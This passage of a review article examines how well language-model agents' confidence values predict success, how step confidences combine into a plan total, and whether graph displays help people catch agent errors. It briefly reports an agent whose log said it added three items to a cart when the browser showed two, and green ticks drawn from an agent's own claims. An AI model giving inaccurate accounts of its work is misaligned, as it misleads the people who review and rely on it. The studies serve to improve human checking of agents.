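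Planner B is also easier to fix. A developer with enough past results can relabel 1.00 as 0.90 and 0.80 as 0.40. This relabelling, called recalibration, brings the ECE to 0 and leaves the AUROC unchanged. No relabelling that keeps the order of the values can improve planner A, because its values don't distinguish failures from successes.

Both measures require knowing which steps were right, which is often unclear in an agent's run. Opening the wrong file might waste ten seconds or ruin everything that follows. Most researchers therefore compare the confidence value at each step with whether the whole task succeeded. A value that predicts task success well can help a user decide whether to stop a run, but it doesn't show which step is at fault.

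### Confidence before the work starts

Someone who approves a plan needs a confidence value before the work is done. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence estimates on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and another estimated the chance of success, first from the task and the existing code, and separately from the finished patch.

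| | Actual success | Predicted before | AUROC before | Predicted after | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.55 |

All three were far too confident and only slightly better than guessing at telling good attempts from bad. If anything, their estimates got worse at separating successes from failures once the patch was finished, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch raises the model's confidence. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. The estimate rose to 82% after the model reviewed a tidy patch, but the patch failed. A tidy plan might well have the same effect.

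After recalibration, GPT-5.2-Codex closely resembled planner A. The ECE of its post-work estimates fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC was still 0.58. Telling the model to look for bugs before answering also lowered the ECE, to 0.30, but reduced confidence in good and bad patches by nearly the same amount. With Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the same instruction reduced confidence more for bad patches, as a reviewer would want, but the samples were again too small to be sure.

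Other tests found varying degrees of overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 percentage points, while two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 to 24 and 38 to 41 points respectively. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that larger and newer models were not generally better at predicting their success on programming tasks, although overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models tested.

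Difficulty explains part of the pattern. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. This would happen if stated confidence hardly changed as tests got harder while the success rate fell. The programming tasks were hard for the models Kaddour and colleagues tested, so easier tasks would probably have shown a smaller gap.

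*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers agents that answered questions and then stated their confidence. When the evidence was clean, Claude Fable 5 got about 89% of answers right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) works out at roughly 0.05. When the evidence was buried, its ECE roughly doubled, and 9 of its 23 wrong answers came with a confidence of 90 or more. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, which leaves little room to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

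### Confidence while the agent works

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that on research tasks, an agent's confidence becomes more informative only very late, even though it should improve as the agent learns more about the task. Five open-weight models (Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6) answered 646 hard questions from three benchmarks, eight times each, using a search engine and a page reader. The agents stated a confidence at every step, and the researchers also computed four measures from word probabilities.

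At the last step, stated confidence predicted failure very well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, no measure averaged above 0.60, and at 90% none reached 0.70. Combining the measures didn't help. If an interface flagged every run with a confidence below 0.8 at the halfway point, 68% of the flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs. If it did the same at the end, 95% of the flagged runs would be failures, but it would catch only 46% of all failures. Confidence was still badly calibrated at the end, with an ECE of 0.34, down from 0.46 halfway.

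Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. On the English web-browsing questions, 87% of runs included at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. An agent's confidence in a line of search it later drops is little guide to the final answer. Consistent with this explanation, confidence was almost unrelated to success just before the last switch and became more closely related over the next five steps. The jump probably also has a simpler cause, which is that the agent has an answer to assess at the last step but often has none halfway through.

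Early confidence was more useful on command-line tasks, where AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Agents switched paths less often on these tasks, perhaps because a command that changes a file is harder to abandon than a web search. The generator plan is more like the command-line tasks because a purchase is also hard to abandon, but applying these figures to it directly would be hard to justify.

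Even where confidence predicts failure, a simpler measure may predict it better. Lin and colleagues ran agents on simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps and compared stated confidence with a rule that only counted how many steps had passed. For Qwen3.5-9B, the step counter had an AUROC of 0.76, and the agent's forecast of success had an AUROC of 0.53. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.77 and 0.29. The counter works because failing runs continue towards the limit. On short question-answering runs, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked its runs better than the counter did, although the forecasts were far too high.

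An AUROC below 0.5, like Llama's, means that failed runs tended to get higher confidence values than successful ones. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports an even lower AUROC of 0.205 for word probabilities on airline tasks, where stated confidence was near chance at 0.485. A developer who noticed this could reverse the scale and get an AUROC of about 0.8, but a user who took high values as a sign of success would be worse off than with no values.

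Lin and colleagues could also check individual steps on the household tasks, because the simulator can calculate how far each state is from the goal. Qwen3.5-9B's first error came about a third of the way through a run on average, and its stated confidence in that action was 0.86. Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence at its first error was 0.84, and its average across all steps works out to about the same, so a display would have had no dip to highlight when the run went wrong. Only about one in ten runs with an error eventually succeeded.

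Training can improve a model's confidence values. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating values at each step that matched the eventual outcome. Training on the model's own live runs of household tasks reduced its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. In a separate experiment on recorded runs, AUROC rose from near chance to 0.68 on household tasks, 0.72 on text adventures and 0.85 on shopping. Here too, a rule that used only the step number and output length outperformed the trained model on household tasks and text adventures. After Hathidara controlled for both factors, the trained values still had some predictive power, while the untrained ones had almost none.

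Hathidara also separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines: recognising which tasks are likely to fail, and telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The trained agent could recognise the tasks likely to fail from its first step, but had much more trouble telling apart its own attempts at the same task. A confidence value like this could help an official decide whether to give the generator job to an agent, but it would be less help in choosing between two plans for the job.

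## How confidence in single steps becomes confidence in the whole plan

The generator plan has four confidence values, one for each source, but the official approving it wants to know how likely the generator is to arrive. A program can calculate this by propagation, which means computing the confidence of later steps from the confidence of what they depend on. Given the same four values, different reasonable-looking rules for this computation put the plan's chance of success between 0.76 and 0.88.

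### Four totals for one plan

Suppose each step works whenever its sources are right, and the hospital can always install the generator once it arrives.

| Rule | Road route | Ferry route | Whole plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest value for joint inputs, highest for alternatives | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Multiply along each route, treat the routes as independent | 0.513 | 0.76 | 0.883 |
| Multiply, but count the stock list once | 0.513 | 0.76 | 0.863 |
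| The same, if every ferry failure comes in weather that also closes the bridge | 0.513 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Friedman and colleagues use the rule in the top row. Each route gets the value of its weakest input, which is 0.6 for the road route (the bridge report) and 0.8 for the ferry route (the timetable). The plan gets the higher of the two, 0.8. This rule is useful because it identifies the weakest input on each route and works even if the values are only rough grades of reliability.

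If the values are read as probabilities, though, the lowest one is the most optimistic figure possible for a step that needs several inputs. It is exact only if the worst input is wrong whenever any other input is wrong. For alternatives, the highest value is the most pessimistic figure possible, because it leaves out the chance that a backup works when the best option fails. In the generator plan, the two errors partly cancel.

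The rule also does not reflect some important changes in the plan's chance of success. If the bridge closes, the plan loses its road route and its chance of success falls from 0.863 to 0.76 (taking the third row as correct), but the display would show 0.80 before and after. A user who refuted the bridge report to see how much the plan relied on it would conclude that the report hardly mattered.

Multiplication treats each value as a probability and assumes that the inputs fail independently. The road route works if the stock list, the map and the bridge report are all right, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.513. For the ferry it is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be

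1 − (1 − 0.513) × (1 − 0.76) = 0.883.

But both routes need the same generator from the same supplier. The formula uses the stock list's 0.95 twice, as if the team had a second supplier to turn to. With a third route as good as the ferry, the formula would give 0.972, which is impossible, since the plan can't be more reliable than a stock list it can't do without. The correct calculation takes the stock list out first and combines only what differs between the routes. The road fails for its own reasons with a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46 and the ferry with a probability of 0.2, so

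0.95 × (1 − 0.46 × 0.2) = 0.863.

By comparing the goal's supporting sets, a program can find the stock list, which appears in both, but not the weather, which no source in the graph mentions. If the ferry stops only in storms that also close the bridge, the road never helps when the ferry fails, and the plan is no more reliable than the ferry alone.

### Long chains

The choice of rule matters most for long plans. If ten steps each have an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With forty such steps, it is about 13%. The lowest-value rule, which uses the confidence of the least certain step for the whole plan, gives 95% in both cases. For a ten-step plan to have a 95% chance of success, each step would need about a 99.5% chance.

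Multiplication has the opposite weakness, because small errors in the values can greatly change the result. If steps labelled 0.95 really succeed 90% of the time, a ten-step plan works 35% of the time instead of 60%. Lin and colleagues found this problem when Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated mathematics or trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for the multiplied values. A simple model trained on past chains corrected most of the error using the same stated values, so a developer with enough records of finished plans may get better estimates by fitting a model of whole-plan confidence to those records.

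The product of the step confidences also depends on how finely the planner divides the work. If the planner splits a step with a confidence of 0.9 into two equally risky steps, each needs a confidence of about 0.95 to keep the overall risk the same. A model that assigns 0.9 to both lowers their combined confidence to 0.81, even though the work is the same.

This sensitivity to length can make a product look more informative than it is. Matsnev combined GPT-5.1's step confidences in several ways to predict which runs would fail. On household tasks, multiplying them worked best, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96. But when Matsnev replaced the confidences with random numbers, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs were longer, and each extra factor below 1 makes the product smaller, even if it is random. (Matsnev defines the score as a geometric mean, which should remove most of this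 effect, but random numbers could hardly have done so well unless the program computed a plain product.) On shopping tasks, the real confidences had an AUROC 0.06 to 0.07 higher than the random numbers.

There is little evidence that giving more weight to the most important steps improves overall confidence estimates. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested a weighting scheme only loosely adapted from SAUP, a method that estimates how critical each step is in its situation. The weighted score beat the unweighted one in 7 of 15 comparisons. No version beat the best simple rule for each case, although that is a hard standard because the best rule is chosen with hindsight.

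### Steps that fail together

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities for each step don't determine the probability that the whole plan succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step plan in which each step succeeds half the time. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the plan works half the time, but if one step needs heads and the other tails, it never works. Multiplying the two step probabilities gives a quarter in both cases.

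For two events with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation *ρ*, the chance that both happen is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The generator plan's chance of success depends on how often the road and the ferry fail together. If their failures are uncorrelated, they coincide 9.2% of the time and the plan's chance of success is 0.863. With a correlation of 0.3, they coincide 15.2% of the time and the chance of success falls to 0.806. It reaches its minimum of 0.76 at a correlation of about 0.54, and it would be 0.95 if the two routes never failed together. The four confidence values are consistent with any chance of success from 0.76 to 0.95.

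A common cause of failure makes a chain of steps more likely to succeed than you would estimate by multiplying the steps' probabilities of success, because the failures are concentrated in fewer attempts, but it makes a backup less useful.

Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on simulated household tasks, counting a step as correct if it took the agent no further from the goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49.0% chance of completing them all without an error, but the agent did so 62.2% of the time. At 50 steps, the estimate was 13.9% and the actual rate was 27.4%. Part of the difference arises because some tasks are easier than others, though a small correlation remained among repeated attempts at the same task.

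The product of the step confidences can be too high because the individual values are overconfident, or too low because the steps tend to succeed together. In the one set of question chains where errors were correlated, overconfidence shifted the product by 0.468 and dependence between steps shifted it by only 0.048, but on the long household tasks the effect of dependence was too large to ignore.

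Multiplying the step values gives the exact chance that a chain of steps succeeds, even if the steps are correlated, as long as each value is the chance that a step succeeds *given that all the earlier ones did*. An interface could prompt for that number directly, with a question such as "If the purchase has gone through and the truck is loaded, how likely is the drive to succeed?" The answers would still have to be accurate, and they would cover only a single chain, so the bridge and the ferry would need separate treatment.

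### Bayesian networks and simulation

A Bayesian network handles common causes by giving them nodes of their own. Each node has a table with its probability for every combination of its inputs, and the program combines the tables. Friedman and colleagues mention Bayesian methods as a possible replacement for their rule. Here is a version of the generator plan with a weather node and invented numbers, chosen so that the bridge and the ferry still average 0.6 and 0.8:

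| | Storm | No storm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of this weather | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bridge can carry the truck | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Ferry runs | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Generator arrives | 0.48 | 0.91 |

The overall chance of success is 0.83, but the bottom row is more useful to someone who has seen the forecast. The network can also be used to reason backwards, from effects to causes. If the ferry company cancels a sailing, the probability of a storm rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the probability that the bridge is usable drops from 0.6 to 0.4. Both the lowest-value rule and multiplication would leave the bridge's probability unchanged.

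The network's drawback is how many numbers it needs. The plan supplied two for the bridge and the ferry, but the network needs five, including how often the ferry runs in a storm, which isn't in any timetable. A node with ten yes-or-no inputs needs a table with 1,024 rows.

Developers can use a fixed rule instead of filling in the tables, but this loses much of the benefit. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a network for a question-answering system with a planner, an evaluator that judges the retrieved evidence, and a generator that writes the answer. In their table, the whole system succeeds only if all three stages do. Unless the stages are also linked to each other, this rule just multiplies their probabilities of success.

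The network was tested with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-Nano on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, HotpotQA and StrategyQA. On HotpotQA, its calibration error was 0.14 and 0.11 for the two models, compared with 0.25 or more for any single stage. On StrategyQA, its error was 0.48 and 0.49, worse than every stage, because it predicted far too many failures. The low error on HotpotQA may be due in large part to the benchmark being hard for these models, since a method that predicts many failures looks well calibrated when most answers are wrong. The network was only slightly better than the generator's own confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA, and slightly worse on StrategyQA.

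Other methods track how much evidence supports a number. The bridge report's 0.6 might mean that engineers know the bridge is closed four days in ten, or that nobody has inspected it for years. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) distinguishes these situations by splitting each value into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. It applies this method to assurance arguments, the structured cases that engineers make for a system's safety. Again, the method needs conditional values for every link, and in the paper's worked example these links left some uncertainty in the conclusion even when the evidence was strong.

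Simulation is the best method for handling timing and retries. The program runs through the plan thousands of times, choosing conditions such as the weather and the state of the bridge at random, and counts how often the generator arrives. The totals so far all assume that the team can switch to the ferry when the road fails. A simulation with clock times would show when that isn't possible, for example when the truck reaches a closed bridge at noon and the last ferry left at eleven. But someone has to supply the driving times, the sailing times and the rule for when to turn back. Ten thousand runs reduce the random error to less than one percentage point, but they don't correct a wrong estimate of how often storms come.

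Multiplying the chances of success for each step assumes that one failed step ruins the plan, which is a particular problem for language model agents because they can retry. Lin and colleagues describe a model that tracks the chances of moving between states until the agent succeeds or fails for good. If an attempt succeeds 70% of the time, fails irrecoverably 10% of the time and leaves the agent free to try again the other 20%, the agent will eventually succeed with probability 0.7 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.875. Retrying uses up steps, however, which helps explain why so few of the household runs with an error succeeded. In about six in ten of those runs, the agent got back to where it had been before the error, but with fewer steps left to finish the task.

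### What people do with the step values

An interface that shows only confidence values for single steps leaves the user to combine them, and people consistently overestimate the chance that every step will succeed. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of events. They overestimated the chance that all the events in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Beyth-Marom's *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, but all of the strategies led to overestimates.

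The lowest-and-highest rule errs in the same directions, so a display that uses it for a long plan will tend to confirm the user's mistake.

The closest evidence on showing step values comes from Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. Forty-one students learned how many coloured marbles were in each of four boxes, then estimated the chance of drawing particular colours from two boxes at once. About half could see their own estimates for the single boxes. Those students overestimated the joint probability by 0.08 on average, and the others by 0.20. Seeing the estimates greatly reduced the error but didn't remove it, even though most of the students had taken a statistics course and were paid for accurate answers.

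Individual students varied widely around this average. By the last round, 8 of the 20 students who could see the values almost never judged two draws together to be more likely than one of them alone, while 6 did so more than 90% of the time. Many students' answers fitted a weighted average with about 80% of the weight on the lower value. Someone who combined the map's 0.9 and the bridge report's 0.6 this way would get 0.66, but the right answer is 0.54. For ten steps at 0.95 each, any average is 0.95. Nilsson and colleagues tested only pairs, but if people also average across longer plans, the error grows with every step.

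Shared sources probably mislead people too. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) observed in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* that people are more confident in predictions based on redundant information, because it looks consistent, although independent information is more useful. People may therefore find two reassuring reports from the same ministry more convincing than two from separate offices.

These points favour showing a total for any plan with more than a few steps, along with the step values so that users can see where the risk lies. The total should come with its main assumption. An official who sees "0.86 if the bridge and ferry fail independently, 0.76 if storms stop both" would know to check the forecast, but might not if the interface showed only "0.86".

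No published experiment seems to have compared step values alone with a propagated total, so it is unknown whether users would judge plans better with the total. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) comes close, but it measured participants' own confidence in three intermediate steps of a decision. Their lowest rating was about half a point below their average on a five-point scale, so the choice of rule for combining the ratings would have changed the total even with three steps.

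## Drawing the steps as a graph and finding errors in them

Two experiments on language model output seem to conflict on whether graphs help people find errors. Students checking solutions to school mathematics problems caught more errors with a graph than with plain text. Employees of a technology firm checking a web agent's finished work missed most of the errors with a flowchart, and did better with a list of the task's requirements. But the graph and the flowchart have little in common beyond boxes and arrows, and neither experiment isolated the effect of the drawing.

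### Checking school mathematics

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each undergraduate from two American universities to one of four formats. Every student judged ten solutions to word problems, each four to seven steps long, and named the faulty step in any solution they rejected. Nine of the ten solutions had an error in one labelled step, and each error was of a different type, such as a wrong operator, a missing step or a failed unit conversion. The researchers excluded four students whose answer times suggested guessing or distraction, which left 125.

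The plain format gave the solution as paragraphs of text. A second format showed the text one step at a time, and a third turned each step into a line of simple code. The graph format had a node for each quantity in the problem, each intermediate value and the final result, with arrows for the operations connecting them.

One of the problems asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom with ten 6-inch tiles along its width and twenty along its length. Suppose a solution says that ten tiles make 6 feet, when they make 5. In the text, this mistake is a phrase in the middle of a paragraph, while in the graph it is a node labeled "width = 6 feet" with arrows from the number of tiles and the tile size, so the reader has everything needed to check it in one place.

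| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Rejecting everything would score 90%, so a format could raise accuracy just by making people more suspicious. The averages don't show how often students accepted the one correct solution, but they do limit how many of the wrong ones students could have rejected. With plain text, students got 7.35 of the ten verdicts right on average. If all of them accepted the correct solution, they rejected 6.35 of the nine wrong ones, or 71%. If none did, they rejected 82%. The same calculation for the graph gives 84% to 95%. Even in the least favourable case, students with the graph rejected slightly more of the wrong solutions than students with plain text.

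Suspicion explains even less of the improvement in finding the faulty step, because a random guess among four to seven steps is right only 14% to 25% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire the students. But it would need that many only if every student had to see every type of error. They could have shown each student five right solutions and five wrong ones, and varied the error types from student to student.

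A bigger problem for designers of plan displays is that the graph format also differed from the plain text in other ways. All three interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, summarised its main quantities, gave each quantity its own colour throughout, and had buttons for moving through the solution. The plain text had none of these features. The stepped text, which had all of them but no graph, achieved 7.1 of the graph's 12.1-point gain in correct verdicts (about 60%) and 13.2 of its 19.1-point gain in finding the faulty step (about 70%).

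The rest may be due to the graph, but the three interactive formats did not differ significantly. With about 31 students per format, a real difference of five points could easily go undetected. The experiment is good evidence that a redesigned display helps people check short solutions, but weak evidence that the graph is what helps.

The statistics also contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues report the same result from a Kruskal–Wallis test, a test for differences among several groups, for verdicts, for finding the faulty step and for time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004). Three different measures would hardly ever give the same value, so at least two are probably copying errors. The follow-up comparisons between pairs of formats have separate results, which support the graph's advantage over plain text for verdicts (p = 0.003) and for finding the faulty step (p < 0.001). No pair of formats differed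 significantly in time, although Zhou and colleagues write in the abstract that interactive formats led to faster responses. The average times for the graph and plain text are seven seconds apart, with a standard deviation of about 40 seconds within each group.

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues compare the formats on each of the nine types of error and find no significant differences. They take this, along with the generally higher scores for the interactive formats, as a sign that the benefit is not specific to particular errors. But each student saw only one solution of each type, so each comparison uses about 31 verdicts per format, and a 12-point difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the graph helps a great deal with wrong operators and not at all with missing steps.

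Finally, the problems were easy for the people checking them. Undergraduates can work out the area of a bathroom floor themselves. Zhou and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that checking a solution is a different task from producing one. That seems fair for code review or spreadsheets, but it is less reassuring for the generator plan, because an official in the capital can't find out whether the bridge is open by studying the graph, however carefully.

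### Checking a web agent's work

The web tasks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used are closer to the generator plan, because whether an answer is right depends on facts in the outside world. In their first study, people used the Magentic-UI agent with its ordinary trace, and some errors got past them. In six runs of the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of those three ended up with the correct answer. On a pizza-ordering task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed that it had added only two.

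For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart, with the agent's main actions as nodes and arrows showing the order in which they happened.
- A short text that justified the answer, with underlined phrases linking to screenshots.
- A list of requirements the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, used each summary to judge finished tasks and could always open the full trace. They could answer that the result was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they didn't have enough information. On some tasks, the researchers counted "not enough information" as a right answer.

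| Summary | Verdicts correct on wrong results | Verdicts correct on right results | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Differences between the tasks could explain much of this poor result for the flowchart. Each summary had its own three tasks, two with wrong results and one with a right result, so one unusually easy task could produce most of the gap. One of the wrong results shown with the requirements list was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, offers a class before 7 am. Many people would doubt that without any display. One of the wrong results shown with the flowchart was a link to a dog genome file on a respectable site, which looks fine unless you know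 that a different site has the right version.

The numbers are also small. The flowchart and the requirements list differ by six verdicts, and even if all the verdicts were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

The list may also have scored better partly because it was harder to follow. People using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the text. Several found the list confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this distance from the process might make people think harder. If so, a version that is easier to follow could lose some of the benefit.

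### How a sensible process hides a wrong result

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong result, the reason they gave most often was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same. Another wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct".

These participants were probably right about the process. A careful person looking for the newest genome file from a certain month would also search for the genome, open a database and copy the link. The agent did something like this but copied the wrong link. A flowchart node that names the action looks the same whether or not the agent did it correctly.

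The same thing could happen with the generator plan. Suppose an agent looks up the bridge report, checks the weight limit and chooses the road. A flowchart of those three actions would satisfy a logistics officer. But if the agent opened the report for a different bridge with a similar name, the flowchart would still show each action accurately and in the right order, even though the truck would be on its way to a bridge that can't carry it.

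A sensible process is some evidence of a right result, but how much depends on how often wrong results come from sensible processes. Let *s* be the share of results that are right, *a* the chance that a right result comes with a process that looks sensible, and *b* the chance that a wrong one does. Then

P(right, given a sensible-looking process) = *s* × *a* / (*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*).

Suppose, for illustration, that half of an agent's results are right (*s* = 0.5), and that the process looks sensible to the user for 95% of right results (*a* = 0.95) and 80% of wrong ones (*b* = 0.8). A user who sees a sensible process should then put the chance that the result is right at 54%, up from 50% before looking. If the display exposed most errors, so that *b* fell to 0.2, the chance would rise to 83%. Agents built on language models are good at producing plausible sequences of actions, so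 *b* stays high for any display that shows only the sequence.

A flowchart of the agent's process can help readers who know what steps to expect notice a missing one, but it doesn't help them spot a step that the agent carried out badly. One participant, who was checking a list of family hikes in Yellowstone, noticed that the agent had never looked at whether the reviewers had children, although the task required it. Others became suspicious when the agent's approach differed from the one they would have taken.

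Seeing evidence on the screen can lead people to accept a wrong answer, just as seeing a sensible process can. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others opened one or two screenshots, missed the one with the problem, and believed they had checked thoroughly.

### Ticks, links and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues dropped the flowchart and linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace. Each of the twelve participants judged eight results, half of which were correct. They used the new interface for four results and the ordinary trace for the other four.

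The rise in accuracy from 73% to 77% amounts to two more correct verdicts, 37 out of 48 instead of 35. The standardised effect was 0.18 (on a scale where 0.2 counts as small), with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94. Neither of the two extra verdicts was on a wrong result:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong results accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

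People using the interface, which was designed to help them find errors, did not find more of them. It may have saved them a little time when they did find one, though the interval for that effect also includes zero. Over all the verdicts, it saved about 12 seconds out of nearly four minutes.

The change in the participants' own confidence is more worrying. Among people who had accepted a result, average confidence on the seven-point scale was:

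| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The result was right | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| The result was wrong | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong result were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one. A manager could have used that difference, for example by asking for a second opinion whenever a reviewer gave a confidence below 4. With the new interface, the difference disappeared. The interface had a large effect (0.85) on the confidence of people who accepted wrong results, but the estimate is based on 11 verdicts in each condition, and its interval, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

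The ticks may be responsible. They looked like the results of an inspection, but the researchers had filled in the list from the agent's own trace. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. One participant said that the display seemed completely confident because a tick can't show degrees of confidence.

Participants also tended to check the easy things, such as redoing the arithmetic or comparing a screenshot with the text beside it, and missed errors elsewhere. In the generator plan, a user might similarly confirm that 0.95 × 0.8 is 0.76 without checking that the ferry timetable is for the right season.

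This study could have missed a real benefit, because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves. That would tend to reduce any difference between the two interfaces. Several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use, so a display might help or hurt more there.

### Better ratings and better answers

Two other systems let people change a graph as well as read it, so their results are not evidence that graphs help people judge plans. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) turned a language model's reasoning into a graph. Users could flag a step, delete it along with everything that followed from it, or add their own. The model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, then continued from the edited version. In the comparison condition, people could read the reasoning but could only accept the answer or have the model start again.

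| Final answers that were right | Reading only | Editable graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| 100 planning tasks, such as conference schedules and travel | 68.0% | 92.0% |

These are large improvements, including on plans. But the scores measure the answers that a person and a model produce together, not whether the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In one example, the model counts 98 legs on a farm's cows and chickens and then adds two for the farmer. The user deletes the extra step and gets the right answer. Anyone who can solve the problem can make this correction, so the score partly measures what users already knew.

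The graph itself may have contributed little. For ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Pather and colleagues link each step only to the next, so the arrows show nothing more than the order of the steps, which a numbered list would also show. A numbered list with the same editing buttons might have worked just as well, but the study didn't test one.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The study had only 24 participants, and the paper includes no significance tests or the number of problems each person handled. The standard test set has 1,319 mathematics problems. Working through them once would take more than 100 hours at the reported average of 285 seconds per task, so the participants presumably worked on a sample.

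Average trust was also higher with the graph, at 4.6 out of 5 compared with 2.8 without it, and usability was 88 out of 100 compared with 66. Sessions ended when the user was satisfied, so users had accepted the 8% of planning answers that were still wrong. An average trust rating can't show whether they trusted those answers less than the correct ones.

*CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings but no performance measure. Its system draws a graph of the user's own reasoning. As the user chats with a language model about a trip, for example, the system extracts beliefs, preferences and constraints and shows which ones limit or determine others. A limited budget might constrain the choice of hotel, and the user can correct that link if it is wrong. Twelve people planned with both this system and an ordinary chat interface that used the same model.

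The average rating across 17 questions rose from 3.3 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. The largest increase, from 2.9 to 6.0, was for whether the model's answers seemed to be based on the user's own reasoning. Ratings of trust and control rose from 3.3 to 5.7. A standard usability questionnaire showed no difference, and participants found the graph more mentally demanding. Wang and colleagues say they had no objective measure of plan quality, so participants may have made better plans or may only have felt more in control of plans that were no better.

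Some of them hardly edited the graph but still said it gave them control, because they could check it to see whether the model had drifted from their priorities. A plan display could plausibly serve the same purpose. For example, a user who sees that the graph has no node for the generator's weight can add one before the agent picks a truck. Ratings can't show whether people reliably notice such gaps, but a test with deliberately omitted constraints could.

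Ratings can also mix different questions. *Graph of Trace* (2026) presents a system that draws a scientific agent's work as a graph while the agent runs. Experts gave the graph 4.43 for how easily they could interpret the agent's work, and gave raw logs and code 2.51 for usability. They clearly liked the graph more, but they didn't have to find an error with either display.

### Why the two experiments differ

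The mathematics graph and the web agent's flowchart differ in nearly every respect that might matter.

| | Mathematics graph | Web agent's flowchart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A node shows | A value and how the solution got it | A summary of an action |
| An arrow shows | Which values a value depends on | Which action came next |
| Length | Four to seven steps | A whole browsing session |
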